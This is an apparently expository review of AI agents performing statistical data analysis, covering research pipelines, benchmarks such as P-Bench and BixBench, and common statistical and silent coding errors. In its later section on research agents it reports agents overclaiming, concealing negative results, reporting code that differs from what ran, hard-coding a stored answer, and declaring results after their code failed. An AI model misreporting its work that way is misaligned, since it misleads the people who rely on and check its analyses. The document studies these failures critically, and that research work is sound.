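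In skeleton-first generation, the model writes a short script that runs from start to finish with its main parts empty, then fills them in one at a time. Girshovitz and colleagues use it in their full pipeline because a long script may not fit in a single response, which they capped at 16,000 tokens (word fragments). The method adds a few model calls and probably helps most with long analyses, where a model writing everything at once can lose track of what later parts need from earlier ones, but Girshovitz and colleagues did not test it separately.

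### Fixed steps and fixed rules

*Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early attempt to put stronger checks around the loop. The system used OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It takes a dataset with a written description and leads the model through 17 fixed steps, from exploring the data and choosing a hypothesis to planning the test, writing the code and drafting a paper. Each step is a separate conversation that includes only selected results from earlier steps, so the model sees less irrelevant material that could confuse it.

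The code has to pass three sets of rule-based checks. The first examines the code before it runs, the second checks for errors and misuse of statistical packages during the run, and the third inspects the output. When a check fails, the system sends the model specific feedback and asks for a new version. After that, the model acts as a reviewer in a second conversation and can ask for further changes.

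Ifargan and colleagues checked the system's papers by hand. On two simple datasets, eight of ten papers had no major errors. They also gave the system the goals of two published studies. For one, all ten papers reproduced the analysis and eight drew the right conclusions. The other study compared many machine-learning models, and 90% of the attempts at it failed. When they asked for fewer models and left the goal otherwise almost unchanged, the error rate dropped to 10–20%.

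The system also failed on a dataset of coronavirus infections among health workers, which came in two files with uneven time intervals. It joined the files incorrectly or combined the intervals in a way that distorted the data. A rule can catch only mistakes that its writer anticipated, and the correct way to join two files depends on what the rows mean. About 15 short comments from a person were enough for the system to produce a sound paper.

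The tracing is still worth copying, though the models are long out of date. In later versions, every number in the paper links to the table it came from, the output file behind that table, and the lines of code that produced the file. Someone checking a claim about drug X could trace "a fall of 4 points" to the line of code that skipped the 60 patients.

### A pipeline with a series of gates

The full pipeline of Girshovitz and colleagues, from July 2026, checks the script against both rules and a written specification. A language model in the role of principal investigator drafts a study protocol, and a second model challenges the protocol's assumptions for at least two rounds. Another agent converts the approved protocol into a structured specification, which lists the design, estimand, population, covariates, statistical model and assumptions, and which all later agents must follow. A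 planning agent then lays out the workflow, looking up each statistical method before committing to it, and a coding agent writes a skeleton of the script before filling it in.

The script faces four gates:

1. A check that it is valid Python.
2. A short run to see whether it starts and produces output in the expected form.
3. An audit, in which another agent compares it with the specification.
4. A run on simulated data with a known answer, which the coding agent cannot see.

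If a script fails at any gate, the pipeline sends it to a fixing agent. After five failed repairs, it writes a new script from scratch. If no script has passed after 12 rounds in all, it returns the last one anyway. The audit trail records what happened, so the user has to read it before trusting the estimate.

Girshovitz and colleagues report how many scripts failed outright at each stage, for explicit questions and for vague versions of the same questions, but not how many final scripts had passed every gate.

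| Scripts that failed outright, out of 33 | One attempt, no pipeline | Pipeline, first draft | After the audit | Final script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit questions | 7 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Vague questions | 5 | 19 | 12 | 11 |

The pipeline's first drafts failed two to four times as often as the single attempts, although Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both. This is probably because the drafts had to satisfy a long protocol with many diagnostics, which gave them more places where they could fail. Almost all the improvement came by the end of the audit, and the rest of the loop fixed one more script out of 66.

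Among the results returned, the pipeline's were not clearly more accurate than those from single attempts. Its estimates were closer to the benchmark's on explicit questions (an average scaled error of 30% against 39%) but further away on vague ones. Only the single attempts produced an effect in the wrong direction, and one case in 66 is too few to support a conclusion. The pipeline cost about $12 per question, more than 80 times as much as a single attempt.

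Completion rates are somewhat unfair to it, though, because some of its missing results were refusals in cases where the data lacked something the method required. The single attempts might have returned a number in those cases anyway. Such refusals could be very useful to a hospital deciding on a drug. However, Girshovitz and colleagues do not count the refusals, and a model raised the objections, so an expert would still need to check whether they were right.

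### A hundred hypotheses about Alzheimer's disease

Saichandran, Elzokm and colleagues (2025) at Boston University ran this kind of loop on real medical records, at a much larger scale. In *Agentic AI for automated hypothesis testing in Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*, they gave their system 100 hypotheses from published research and a dataset of 48,876 participants and 750 variables. All four agents use the same small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. The first selects and cleans the relevant variables, the second plans the analysis, the third writes and runs the code, and the fourth criticises the result.

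The critic chooses among three verdicts: null rejected, null not rejected, or not testable. If the code crashes, the critic may only give debugging advice. This rule prevents a mistake that Wang and colleagues found in single-attempt agents, which sometimes called a hypothesis true or false after their code had failed.

Averaged over repeated runs, the system rejected the null hypothesis for 42.0 of the 100 hypotheses, failed to reject it for 16.6, and called 41.4 not testable. The share called not testable is surprisingly high, because Saichandran and colleagues had chosen hypotheses that matched the variables in the dataset. Either their matching was loose or the system labeled many testable hypotheses as not testable. With random subsets of the participants, rejections rose from 10.4 at 100 people to 35.4 at 10,000, as expected, since larger samples give a test more power.

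They also ran 100 hypotheses from other areas of medicine as a control. The system classified 85.2 as not testable, rejected the null hypothesis for 7.6 and did not reject it for 7.2. The dataset happened to cover the remaining 15 or so, such as the claim that obesity increases the risk of sleep apnoea. That claim is well established, so rejecting the null hypothesis is probably correct. The control therefore measures whether the system detects missing data, which it mostly does. It does not measure the false positive rate, which would require hypotheses that the data could test and that were known to be false.

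The system's design gives reason to expect false positives. Its flow diagram sends a hypothesis back for another round, with a new plan and possibly new variables, when the null hypothesis is not rejected, but includes no recheck for a hypothesis that succeeds. If a false hypothesis had three independent chances to pass a test at the 0.05 level, it would pass at least once about 14% of the time. Attempts on the same data are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

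The other problem appears in the one analysis that the paper shows in full, which tests whether drinking alcohol is associated with a higher risk of dementia. The code ran at the first attempt, and the system found a significant association for each of the five levels of drinking it compared. It measured the strength of these associations with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1 and so cannot show whether drinkers had more or less dementia. The critic, which had instructions to check the direction of the effect, still reported that the direction supported the hypothesis. If the five levels cover everyone in the comparison, they cannot all have a higher risk than the rest, so at least one of the associations must be with a lower risk. The analysis also did not adjust for age, although the first agent had selected it as a relevant variable.

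### What current agents score

Benchmark scores on short tasks have risen very fast. In BixBench, an agent explores a biological dataset and answers a specific question about it. When FutureHouse introduced the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the open questions correctly and GPT-4o 9%. By September 2026, *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) had reported a score of 82.4% (169 of 205 questions) for the system it describes.

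Some of the early failures came from ambiguous questions. A revised set of 50 removes or rewrites these, and *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports 98% for GPT-5.5 with web access and packaged instructions for scientific software. The agent's one miss was more a disagreement about the specification than a coding error. The question involved a score that becomes more negative the more a cell depends on a gene. The agent correctly calculated the correlations with the raw score, but the reference answer is based on the score with its sign reversed.

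Anthropic's BioMysteryBench requires longer investigations of real datasets. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) leaderboard for 5 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 81.1% at $2.95 per test, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 79.6% at $0.37. ScienceAgentBench, an older test drawn from published studies, has tasks closer in size to those in BixBench. Sun and colleagues put its average solution at 40 lines of code, compared with 114 in their own benchmark.

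Scores are much lower when agents have to rebuild a whole study. In BixBench3, an agent receives a published biology paper's raw data, averaging 67 gigabytes, along with the research objective and the methods to use. It must produce the tables and other data files behind the findings. The benchmark has 138 of these files across 20 studies. Koch and colleagues worked with experts to set a threshold for how close a file must be to the original to keep its main scientific meaning, and a file passes if it meets that threshold. The best model in August, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 48%. On the later leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon leads with 52% at $59 per task, while GPT-6 Sol scores 47% at $13. With only 20 studies, the gaps between the leading models are too small to mean much.

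The difference is partly due to the size of the data and the length of the analysis. Models averaged 10% on the BixBench3 studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data, and files that needed three or more steps of analysis passed less often than those that needed one or two. Some failures are weak evidence of poor scientific skill. Claude Opus 5 lost points by saving files in the wrong format, and an agent could also lose points for avoiding an error in the original paper.

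High scores can also overstate how well agents analyze data. Nie and colleagues withheld the data files from three other benchmarks and found that models could still answer many of the questions. Performance on DiscoveryBench fell by only 44%, so more than half of it had not depended on the data. An agent that already knows the published answer can reach it with a faulty program, but it can't do this for a new hypothesis, which has no published answer.

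The drug X analysis, with a few tables and a single estimate, is much closer in size to the short tasks than to a BixBench3 study. A current agent could probably write that program correctly most of the time if someone had first decided how to handle the blank entries in `discharge_meds`.

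## Choosing a statistical test that fits the data

A p-value depends on the null hypothesis and on assumptions about how the data arose. In the ten-donor example, the calculation assumed that each donor's interleukin-2 level rose or fell independently of the others. If several donors were siblings, 11/1,024 could be the wrong p-value, even if the agent followed its specification exactly and its code had no bugs.

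Five common features of real data cause this problem:

| Feature of the data | Wrong default | Suitable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers (a few extreme values) | Ordinary linear regression | Spearman's rank test or robust regression |
| Clustered observations | Any test that treats every row as independent | Mixed-effects model, or standard errors calculated by cluster |
| Unequal variances | Student's t-test | Welch's t-test |
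| Censored times (follow-up ends before the event) | Average time among people who had the event | Log-rank test or Cox regression |
| Confounding | Direct comparison of the two groups | Comparison within similar subgroups, regression adjustment or an instrumental variable |

### A correlation that depends on one tumour

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of whether mutation burden, the number of mutations in a tumour's DNA, is associated with tumour purity, the share of cells in a sample that are cancerous. A few tumours had extreme values. Linear regression, which fits a straight line, gave a highly significant association that came from those few tumours. Spearman's test, which replaces each value with its rank, showed no significant association. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers but still ran the regression and reported a discovery.

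An invented dataset of ten tumours shows how this happens. Nine of them have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 mutations per million letters of DNA, with purities of 50, 60, 40, 55, 45, 55, 40, 60 and 50% in the same order. These nine show no trend. The tenth has 100 mutations per million letters and a purity of 95%. Regression on all ten gives a p-value of 0.0007, because the tenth tumour is so far from the others that it almost determines the fitted line by itself. Spearman's test gives a p-value of 0.44, because it uses only the ranks, and 100 ranks just one place above 9.

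A rank test is not always the right choice, though. The extreme value could be a typing error that someone should correct, or it could come from a tumour that really does mutate unusually fast. Spearman's test also checks only whether purity tends to rise or fall as mutations increase, while regression estimates how much purity changes with each extra mutation. An analyst who needs that slope could use robust regression, which limits the influence of any single point.

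Like many of the agents that Peng and colleagues tested on industrial data, GPT-5.4 had the information it needed but did not act on it.

### Clusters

Patients on the same ward share doctors and nurses, so their outcomes tend to be similar. Suppose 20 wards give every patient drug X and 20 give it to nobody, with 50 patients on each ward. The readmission rate is 14% with the drug and 18% without it. A test that treats the 2,000 patients as independent gives a p-value of 0.015.

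The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between two patients on the same ward. Even if ρ is 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. The 2,000 patients then provide about as much information as 1,010 independent ones, and the p-value rises to about 0.08. The specification for drug X has no rule for handling such correlation, although its patients come from several hospitals.

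Treating related observations as independent can change whether a result appears significant. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports pilot data in which three language models reviewed the same code changes. When the analysis treated all the reviews as independent, code quality appeared to affect the token cost of review (p = 0.044). The p-value rose to 0.19 with standard errors clustered by code change, and to 0.25 with clustering by repository.

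Switching to a rank test does not help when the analysis treats cells from one biological sample as independent. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) points out that the Mann–Whitney test, a rank test for two groups, has the same problem. Sometimes the data do not show which observations belong together. In many genetic screens, some cells descend from a common ancestor but carry no label to identify it, according to *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026). An agent could not find those clusters by inspecting the columns, so someone who knows the experiment has to point them out.

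### Unequal variances

Student's t-test combines the variances of the two groups into a single estimate. Suppose two treatments lead to the same average hospital stay, but stays have a standard deviation of 3 days among 20 patients on one treatment and 1 day among 100 patients on the other. The larger, less variable group dominates the estimate, so the test understates the uncertainty in the smaller group's mean. It would reject the true null hypothesis more than a quarter of the time instead of the intended 5%. If the standard deviations were swapped, the test would almost never reject a true null hypothesis, but it would also miss many real differences.

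Welch's t-test estimates each group's variance separately and loses little statistical power when the variances are equal, so it is a sensible default. *Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models* recommends a non-parametric test, such as Mann–Whitney, when the data are also far from a bell curve. This advice is common, but the Mann–Whitney test compares whole distributions, so when the spreads differ, a small p-value does not necessarily mean that one group's typical value is higher.

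### Censored times

A patient's time to readmission is censored if the study ends or the patient moves away before any readmission. Suppose 5% of the patients still at home are readmitted each month, with or without drug X. Hospitals have followed the untreated patients for 12 months but the treated patients for only 3. Among patients who were readmitted, the average time to readmission is about 5.4 months without the drug and 1.5 months with it. The drug seems to cause readmission almost four months sooner only because later readmissions in the treated group have not happened yet.

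The log-rank test avoids this by comparing, at each readmission, only the patients still in the study. Cox regression can also adjust for covariates. It estimates a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups, and assumes this ratio stays constant over time.

Cox regression assumes that hazard ratios stay constant over time, and that assumption also needs checking. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) uses Cox regression to study how long code written by AI agents lasts, and the assumption failed the check in every model. The researchers therefore interpreted each hazard ratio as an average over the study period and also estimated separate ratios for shorter periods. One comparison had only 31 repositories, and clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters. That comparison could detect only hazard ratios below 0.32 or above 3.13,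 so the researchers reported "no detectable difference" rather than calling the groups equal.

### Confounding

Confounding occurs when something else affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose drug X has no effect on readmission, and 10% of patients with mild heart failure and 30% of those with severe heart failure are readmitted. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to mild cases, so 200 of the 1,000 treated patients have severe heart failure, compared with 500 of the 1,000 untreated ones. Readmissions are then 14% with the drug and 20% without it, and a direct comparison gives a p-value of about 0.0003, even though the drug makes no difference within either the mild or the severe group.

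The covariates in the drug X specification deal with this only if they capture severity well. When the important characteristic is missing from the data, an analyst may be able to use an instrumental variable, which changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Mendelian randomization, for example, uses inherited genetic variants as instruments.

Current agents seem to handle some forms of confounding well. On the synthetic biobank of *DrugTargetWorld*, each model nominated a planted confounded protein as a drug target in fewer than 9% of the runs that contained one. Claude Opus 5 checked the strength of its instruments in 59 of 60 runs.

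### Naming the test and finding the problem

Language models usually choose the right statistical test for a described situation. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Explanatory Quality of Large Language Models* (Shukla, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tested six free chatbots on 20 short scenarios, and all six named the right test every time. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Selecting Appropriate Statistical Tests* (Paolella and Tadinada, 2026) gave four chatbots the objectives of 40 published health studies, and the chatbots matched the published method in 75% to 85% of cases.

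*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 404 statistics questions, of which GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% correctly. All the models did worse at analysing data with statistical software than at answering questions about concepts.

P-Bench, which Miao and colleagues released in August 2026, requires the agent to find the problem in the data. Each of its 425 tasks provides a research question, a dataset and a description of the variables, but does not name a method. The agent writes and runs code in the statistical language R, then reports a p-value and whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The tasks cover economics, biology and medicine and use 17 categories of method, none of which accounts for more than 19% of the tasks.

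Miao and colleagues built the answer keys from claims in published papers and biostatistics course notes. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked each claim to its data and reran the analysis. It used the original researchers' code for economics papers and rebuilt the analysis from the methods section for biology papers. The p-value in the key comes from the log of that run. The team dropped claims they could not reproduce, and reviewers trained in statistics audited every finished task. Some datasets contain planted problems, such as outliers.

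The easy set has 203 tasks and the hard set has 222. A task is hard if its reference method needs careful checking of assumptions, as Cox regression does, or if its data contain a planted problem.

### Two scores

The decision score, which Miao and colleagues call "Raw", counts an answer as correct if the agent rejects the null hypothesis when the key does and retains it when the key does. The strict score also requires the agent's p-value to be close to the reference value. It measures closeness on the z-scale, where each p-value becomes the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve at which a two-sided test would give that p-value:

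z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z of 1.96. The strict score allows a difference of less than 0.5.

Suppose the key has a p-value of 0.01 and the agent reports 0.0001. Both lead to rejecting the null hypothesis, so the agent's decision is correct. But the z-values, 2.58 and 3.89, differ by 1.31, so the answer fails the strict score. P-values of 0.5 and 0.6 are much further apart, yet their z-values, 0.67 and 0.52, are close enough to pass. This makes sense because p-values of 0.5 and 0.6 both indicate almost no evidence against the null hypothesis, whereas 0.0001 is much stronger evidence than 0.01.

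| Average over three attempts (%) | Easy, decision | Easy, strict | Hard, decision | Hard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 76.9 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

GPT-5.4 made the right decision on only 58.3% of hard tasks, a poor result given that random guessing would be right half the time. Scores can fall below 50% because an unreadable answer counts as wrong. Only about half of GPT-5.4's correct decisions on hard tasks came with a p-value close to the reference. Doubling the permitted difference to 1 raises its strict score to only 38.4%.

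Running GPT-5.4 several times and taking a vote would probably not help much. On 32% of the hard tasks, none of its three attempts reached the right decision. If its mistakes were spread randomly across tasks and attempts, that figure would be about 7%, so the agent seems to repeat the same mistakes when given the same data.

### Training an agent on p-values

Miao and colleagues then trained Fisher-R1, an open-weight agent, starting from two small Qwen models. They needed thousands of tasks with known answers, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write simulation programs for 27 statistical methods. Each program creates a dataset, runs the intended method on it and saves the p-value as the answer. They varied the sample size, effect size and wording to produce 8,642 tasks. Some prompts contained a hint about the data, for example that devices still in use at the end of a study have censored lifetimes.

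In one simulated task, the question is whether two groups of servers have different distributions of response time. The times are heavily skewed. The Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value of 0.018 and Welch's t-test gives 0.071, so the choice of test determines the decision. The answer key lists Mann–Whitney as correct, and that test suits this question, but Welch's test would have been more appropriate for a question about average response time.

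Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved a sample of the tasks, following the same sequence of steps each time: inspect the data, examine distributions and missing values, check the assumptions of the likely method, run the analysis, and draw a conclusion. In the first stage of training, the Qwen models learned to reproduce 3,851 of these solutions, all of which had reached the right decision.

Reinforcement learning came next. The model attempted each task eight times, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. An answer in the required format earned

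reward = 0.9 × e^(−|difference in z|) + 0.1 if the decision is correct

with z-values above 5 counted as 5. An agent that reports 0.0001 when the key is 0.01 earns 0.34. One that reports 0.06 when the key is 0.04 earns 0.76, although its decision is wrong. The formula therefore rewards measuring the evidence accurately much more than landing on the right side of 0.05.

Training with both imitation and reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. The smaller 7B model's strict score on hard tasks was 13.2% before training, 14.3% after imitation only, 25.2% after reinforcement learning only and 30.6% after both. Fisher-R1-14B has the best hard-task scores in the table, but it beats GPT-5.4 on the strict score by only about six tasks out of 222, which is too few to establish that it is better. GPT-5.4 makes more correct decisions on easy tasks.

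Much of the improvement came from the model completing more analyses. Miao and colleagues examined one attempt by the 7B model at each task before training and one after. Strict successes rose from 124 to 212. Operational failures fell from 185 to 36, while wrong choices of method fell only from 50 to 29. Spearman tasks account for 35 of the 88 additional successes, so part of what the model learned may be a general preference for rank tests.

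Of the 213 tasks that the trained model still failed, 78 involved a badly specified statistical model or study design, including 29 that used the wrong method, and 65 involved mishandled data problems. None failed because of a calculation error alone. Under the strict score, the trained model passed 57% of tasks with clean data but only 23% of those with planted problems, where checking assumptions matters most.

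### Is the answer key right?

P-Bench treats one reference analysis as correct for each task, although other defensible analyses may give different p-values. One task is to test whether seriously ill patients in a coma are more likely to die in hospital than patients with other conditions. The data cover 9,105 patients, but the reference analysis uses 5,732 after filtering and handling of missing values. Its p-value is 0.0001 (z = 3.89). An analyst who estimated the missing values could keep more patients. With all 9,105, z would rise to about 4.9 if the association were equally strong. The resulting p-value would fail the strict score, even though the analysis might be better.

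The reference could also be wrong. Matching a published result shows that the analysis is reproducible, but not that its assumptions hold. Paolella and Tadinada acknowledge this weakness in their own comparison, since published studies often misuse statistics. The tumour example also depends on the reference, because GPT-5.4's result counts as a false discovery only if Spearman's test is the right choice. That choice is easy to defend, but the strict scores probably understate how often agents produce a reasonable analysis.

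Reasonable alternative analyses are a weaker explanation for the decision scores. They can reverse a decision when the p-value is close to 0.05, but this is unlikely to account for four wrong decisions in ten. However, every P-Bench task tests a single hypothesis at a fixed threshold of 0.05, and the benchmark does not cover correction for multiple tests or whether an effect is large enough to matter.

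### Newer models

No P-Bench scores appear to be public for models newer than those in the table, the latest of which, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. Results on other benchmarks suggest that the technical side has improved quickly. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) includes five tasks on predicting cancer survival from censored data, with scoring that accounts for the censoring. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed all five, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed three. But the tasks required agents to predict survival times, not to decide whether a hypothesis holds.

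*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of judgment by giving 36 claims from published Alzheimer's research to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, along with unfiltered data on 5,029 participants. Each model judged three times whether each claim was supported, contradicted or undetermined. All the reported numbers were reproducible, and the code passed every check for data-processing errors. Yet each model agreed with experts in only 73.1% of its judgments.

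Neither model ever called a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported. They disagreed with the experts about whether the evidence was strong enough for a conclusion. In one case, 6 of 36 people with two signs of Alzheimer's disease, amyloid and tau, developed dementia, compared with 2 of more than 340 people without them. GPT-6 Astra called the claim undetermined because there were so few cases, although its own confidence interval excluded "no effect". In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 called an association supported although it reappeared in only 68% of random resamples of the participants. In one run, it relied on 94% of its alternative analyses being significant, but those analyses all used the same people, so they were not independent evidence.

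Clearer instructions can help models act on a failed check. Peng and colleagues also tested three recent OpenAI models on genetic studies that compare people with and without a disease. If the two groups differ in ancestry, harmless variants can appear to be linked to the disease, so the agent must check for this before testing for associations. The models stopped correctly in four of six cases when the instructions explained what a failed check meant for the next step, but never stopped when the instructions gave only the numerical thresholds. Six cases is a very small sample, and the same change made no difference in a set of gene-activity tasks, where the models stopped correctly every time.

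*Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* takes the stricter view that researchers should not let a language model choose the test at all, because a model makes it too easy to try analyses until one gives a significant result. Fixing the test in the specification removes much of that risk. The specification can also name the checks and what to do if they fail. For drug X, it could require standard errors clustered by hospital, and tell the agent to stop and consult a statistician if there are too few hospitals for these errors to be reliable.

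## Errors that leave the program running

A silent error is a mistake that produces a wrong result without an error message. Choosing an unsuitable test is one kind. Many others occur earlier, when the program reads the data, or later, when the agent writes up the result. Sorting them by the stage where they occur helps because the evidence for each kind appears in a different place. The examples here are invented mistakes in the drug X analysis.

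| Where the error enters | Example | Evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and joining files | A patient with four blood tests becomes four patients | More rows than patients |
| Units and codes | One hospital writes "E" for an emergency admission, and the program looks for "emergency" | That hospital has no readmissions at all |
| Missing values | The program treats 999, the code for a missing kidney result, as a measurement | An implausible average |
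| Building variables | A patient's "next admission" belongs to the next patient in the file | Negative numbers of days between stays |
| A model that differs from the plan | The agent reports adjusting for age, but the code never uses age | No age column in the line that fits the model |
| Leakage | A model for use at admission includes length of stay | Accuracy drops when that column goes |
| Invented data | The program cannot find a file and simulates patients instead | A random-number generator where the code should open a file |
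| A conclusion that exceeds the result | The abstract credits drug X with a benefit although the interval includes zero | An interval in the output file that doesn't match the abstract |

### Joins that add or lose rows

The drug X analysis adjusts for kidney function. Suppose the hospitals keep kidney tests in a separate table with one row per test, so the program has to join that table to the list of patients. If every patient had four tests, a careless join turns 2,000 patients into 8,000 rows.

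| | One row per patient | Four rows per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Readmitted with drug X | 16% | 16% |
| Readmitted without it | 18% | 18% |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.7 points | 0.84 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −5.3 to +1.3 points | −3.6 to −0.4 points |
| p-value | 0.23 | 0.017 |
| Outcome under the specification | Inconclusive | Supports the hypothesis |

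The readmission rates stay the same, so the estimate looks correct. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The program counts four times too many observations, so it reports half the true standard error. If the drug did nothing, the program would still find a significant difference about 33% of the time instead of 5%. The specification's minimum of 820 patients per group won't catch the error if the program counts rows, because 205 patients with four tests each would pass.

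In practice, sicker patients have more tests, so the estimate is wrong too. If readmitted patients had four tests and everyone else had two, the apparent fall in readmissions would grow from 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. The overall readmission rate would also rise from 17% to 29%, which a doctor at one of the hospitals might notice.

Joins can also lose rows. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), which looks for coordination among AI agents that edited a set of wikis, describes an analysis that lost exactly the group it was meant to study. The program removed agents with few edits, which seems reasonable, but it did so before matching edits to the deletion and re-creation of pages, so any page written entirely by such agents disappeared from the matching. The researchers had to fix three bugs, each of which had hidden the next.

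In the drug X data, this could happen if one hospital's patient numbers begin with zeros and the program drops the zeros from one file but not the other. None of that hospital's patients would match a later admission, so the program would count them all as not readmitted. If that hospital prescribes drug X more often than other hospitals do, the drug would appear to work.

A program may also handle today's file correctly and next month's incorrectly, for example when a hospital sends corrections as extra rows. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests data pipelines written by agents for this kind of failure. It predicted a gap of 15–45% for most open-weight models, and seven of the eight sets of runs exceeded that range.

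### Units, codes and missing values

Code that calculates in the wrong units can still run without an error. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for astrophysics, on 18 tasks. Fourteen required the agent to reproduce a reference curve using CAMB, a program that models the oldest light in the universe. In one task, most attempts left out a setting that controls how CAMB scales its output, and the resulting curve was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The agent had CAMB's documentation, but the documentation did not prescribe unit conventions for that curve.

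In another task, the agent constructed a variable incorrectly. It correctly calculated how well a procedure removes gravitational distortion at each angular scale, but then averaged the results into a single number when the task called for a curve. It scored 0.02 out of 1.

The other four tasks were longer research problems. One asked for the mass at which the relation between a planet's mass and radius changes. One attempt gave the logarithm of this mass as 4.94, which Rawat and Flek considered impossible to compare with the published value of 127 Earth masses. If the logarithm is natural, the answer is 140 Earth masses, which is within the published margin of error. If it is base 10, the answer is about 87,000 Earth masses, which is the mass of a small star.

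Agents may well choose the wrong settings more often than the wrong tool. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) cites TerraBench, a set of 403 Earth-system data tasks that scores tool choice separately from the numerical answer. Agents did far better on tool choice. More than 84% of their numerical results fell outside the permitted tolerance, and a main cause was that they gave the tool the wrong region, period or parameters.

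Missing values often appear in data as ordinary numbers. Suppose the average kidney filtration rate among heart-failure patients is 60 millilitres per minute, and 5% of the results are missing and recorded as 999. A program that treats 999 as a measurement reports an average of 107, about what a healthy young adult would have. It also puts every patient with a missing result in the group with the best kidney function.

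Blanks cause a different problem in a key, the column that a join uses to match rows. The Python library pandas matches blank keys to one another, so 50 patients without an ID and 40 admissions without one produce 2,000 false matches. This case is easy to forget. *ArrivalBench* reports a defect in its own testing software of a kind that had already been fixed twice. The test for it had put missing values in ordinary columns but never in a key.

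### Code that does not match the report

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors across whole research projects. The researchers built 100 tasks from published research in seven scientific domains and gave every task to eight agents, each a different combination of a model and the software that runs it. The agents received a description of the state of the field and an unresolved problem, but not the original method or findings. They had to plan a study, search the literature, run the analysis, write a report and review their own work.

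An AI judge then checked each of the 800 reports against the code, logs and data behind it for 45 kinds of failure. Experts had labelled 50 of the runs for failures. On those runs, the experts agreed with about 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found about 81% of the failures the experts had labelled.

| Failure | Share of 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a serious flaw in its own work and reports the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
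| It overclaims and conceals negative results | 78.1% |
| Its conclusion does not follow from its method | 77.5% |
| Its code differs from the method it reports | 72.1% |
| It validates the result in a circular way | 69.0% |
| It replaces the measure the task needs with another | 68.1% |

These rates are very high, partly because the categories are broad. The average run had about 16 of the 45 failures, and a minor mismatch counts the same as one that reverses the result. Seventy of the tasks were also open-ended, with no score to show the agent whether it was making progress. The drug X analysis has a full specification, so an agent has much less room to go wrong.

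The 72.1% refers to differences between the code and the report, so an agent that abandoned its plan and openly described what it did instead would not count. One task in quantum error correction asked for a search through many possible arrangements to find the one with the fewest errors. The agent submitted a program that contained a real search but wrote out a stored answer unless someone changed a setting. The agent described this setup openly in the program's comments, and Fei and colleagues think the stored answer probably came from an earlier run of the search. Still, the search did not happen when the program ran by default, and only someone who traced which branch of the code had run would know.

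Circular validation means giving a method a test it cannot fail. For example, an agent might simulate patients in whom drug X lowers readmissions by 4 points, analyse the simulated data, find a fall of 4 points and present this as evidence about the drug. The simulation could show that the code works, but it contains no information about real patients.

An agent may also change the measure it was told to use. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a later version of Sakana AI's system. They invented a puzzle in which a system must learn a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes, so that no model could have seen the answer in training, and specified two equally valid measures of accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such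 as the training loss. In half of Agent Laboratory's runs, the instructions listed the measure based on shapes first, and in all of those runs the system reported only that measure. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system was choosing the more flattering measure. The choices seem arbitrary, which is less worrying than deliberate selection but makes the results hard to compare.

### How leakage arises

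Leakage occurs when an analysis uses information that would not be available in the situation the result is supposed to describe. It is best known from prediction, where an analyst fits a model to some of the data and measures its accuracy on data held out until then. The measured accuracy is meaningful only if the analyst builds and applies the model without using information about the held-out cases that would be unavailable for new ones.

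The simplest leak is a column filled in after the prediction would be made. Length of stay helps to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, but nobody knows it on the day of admission. Related records can also cause leakage. If one scan of a patient is in the training data and another is in the held-out data, a model can do well by recognising the patient. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the telltale sign is much higher accuracy when analysts split the data by row than when they split it by patient.

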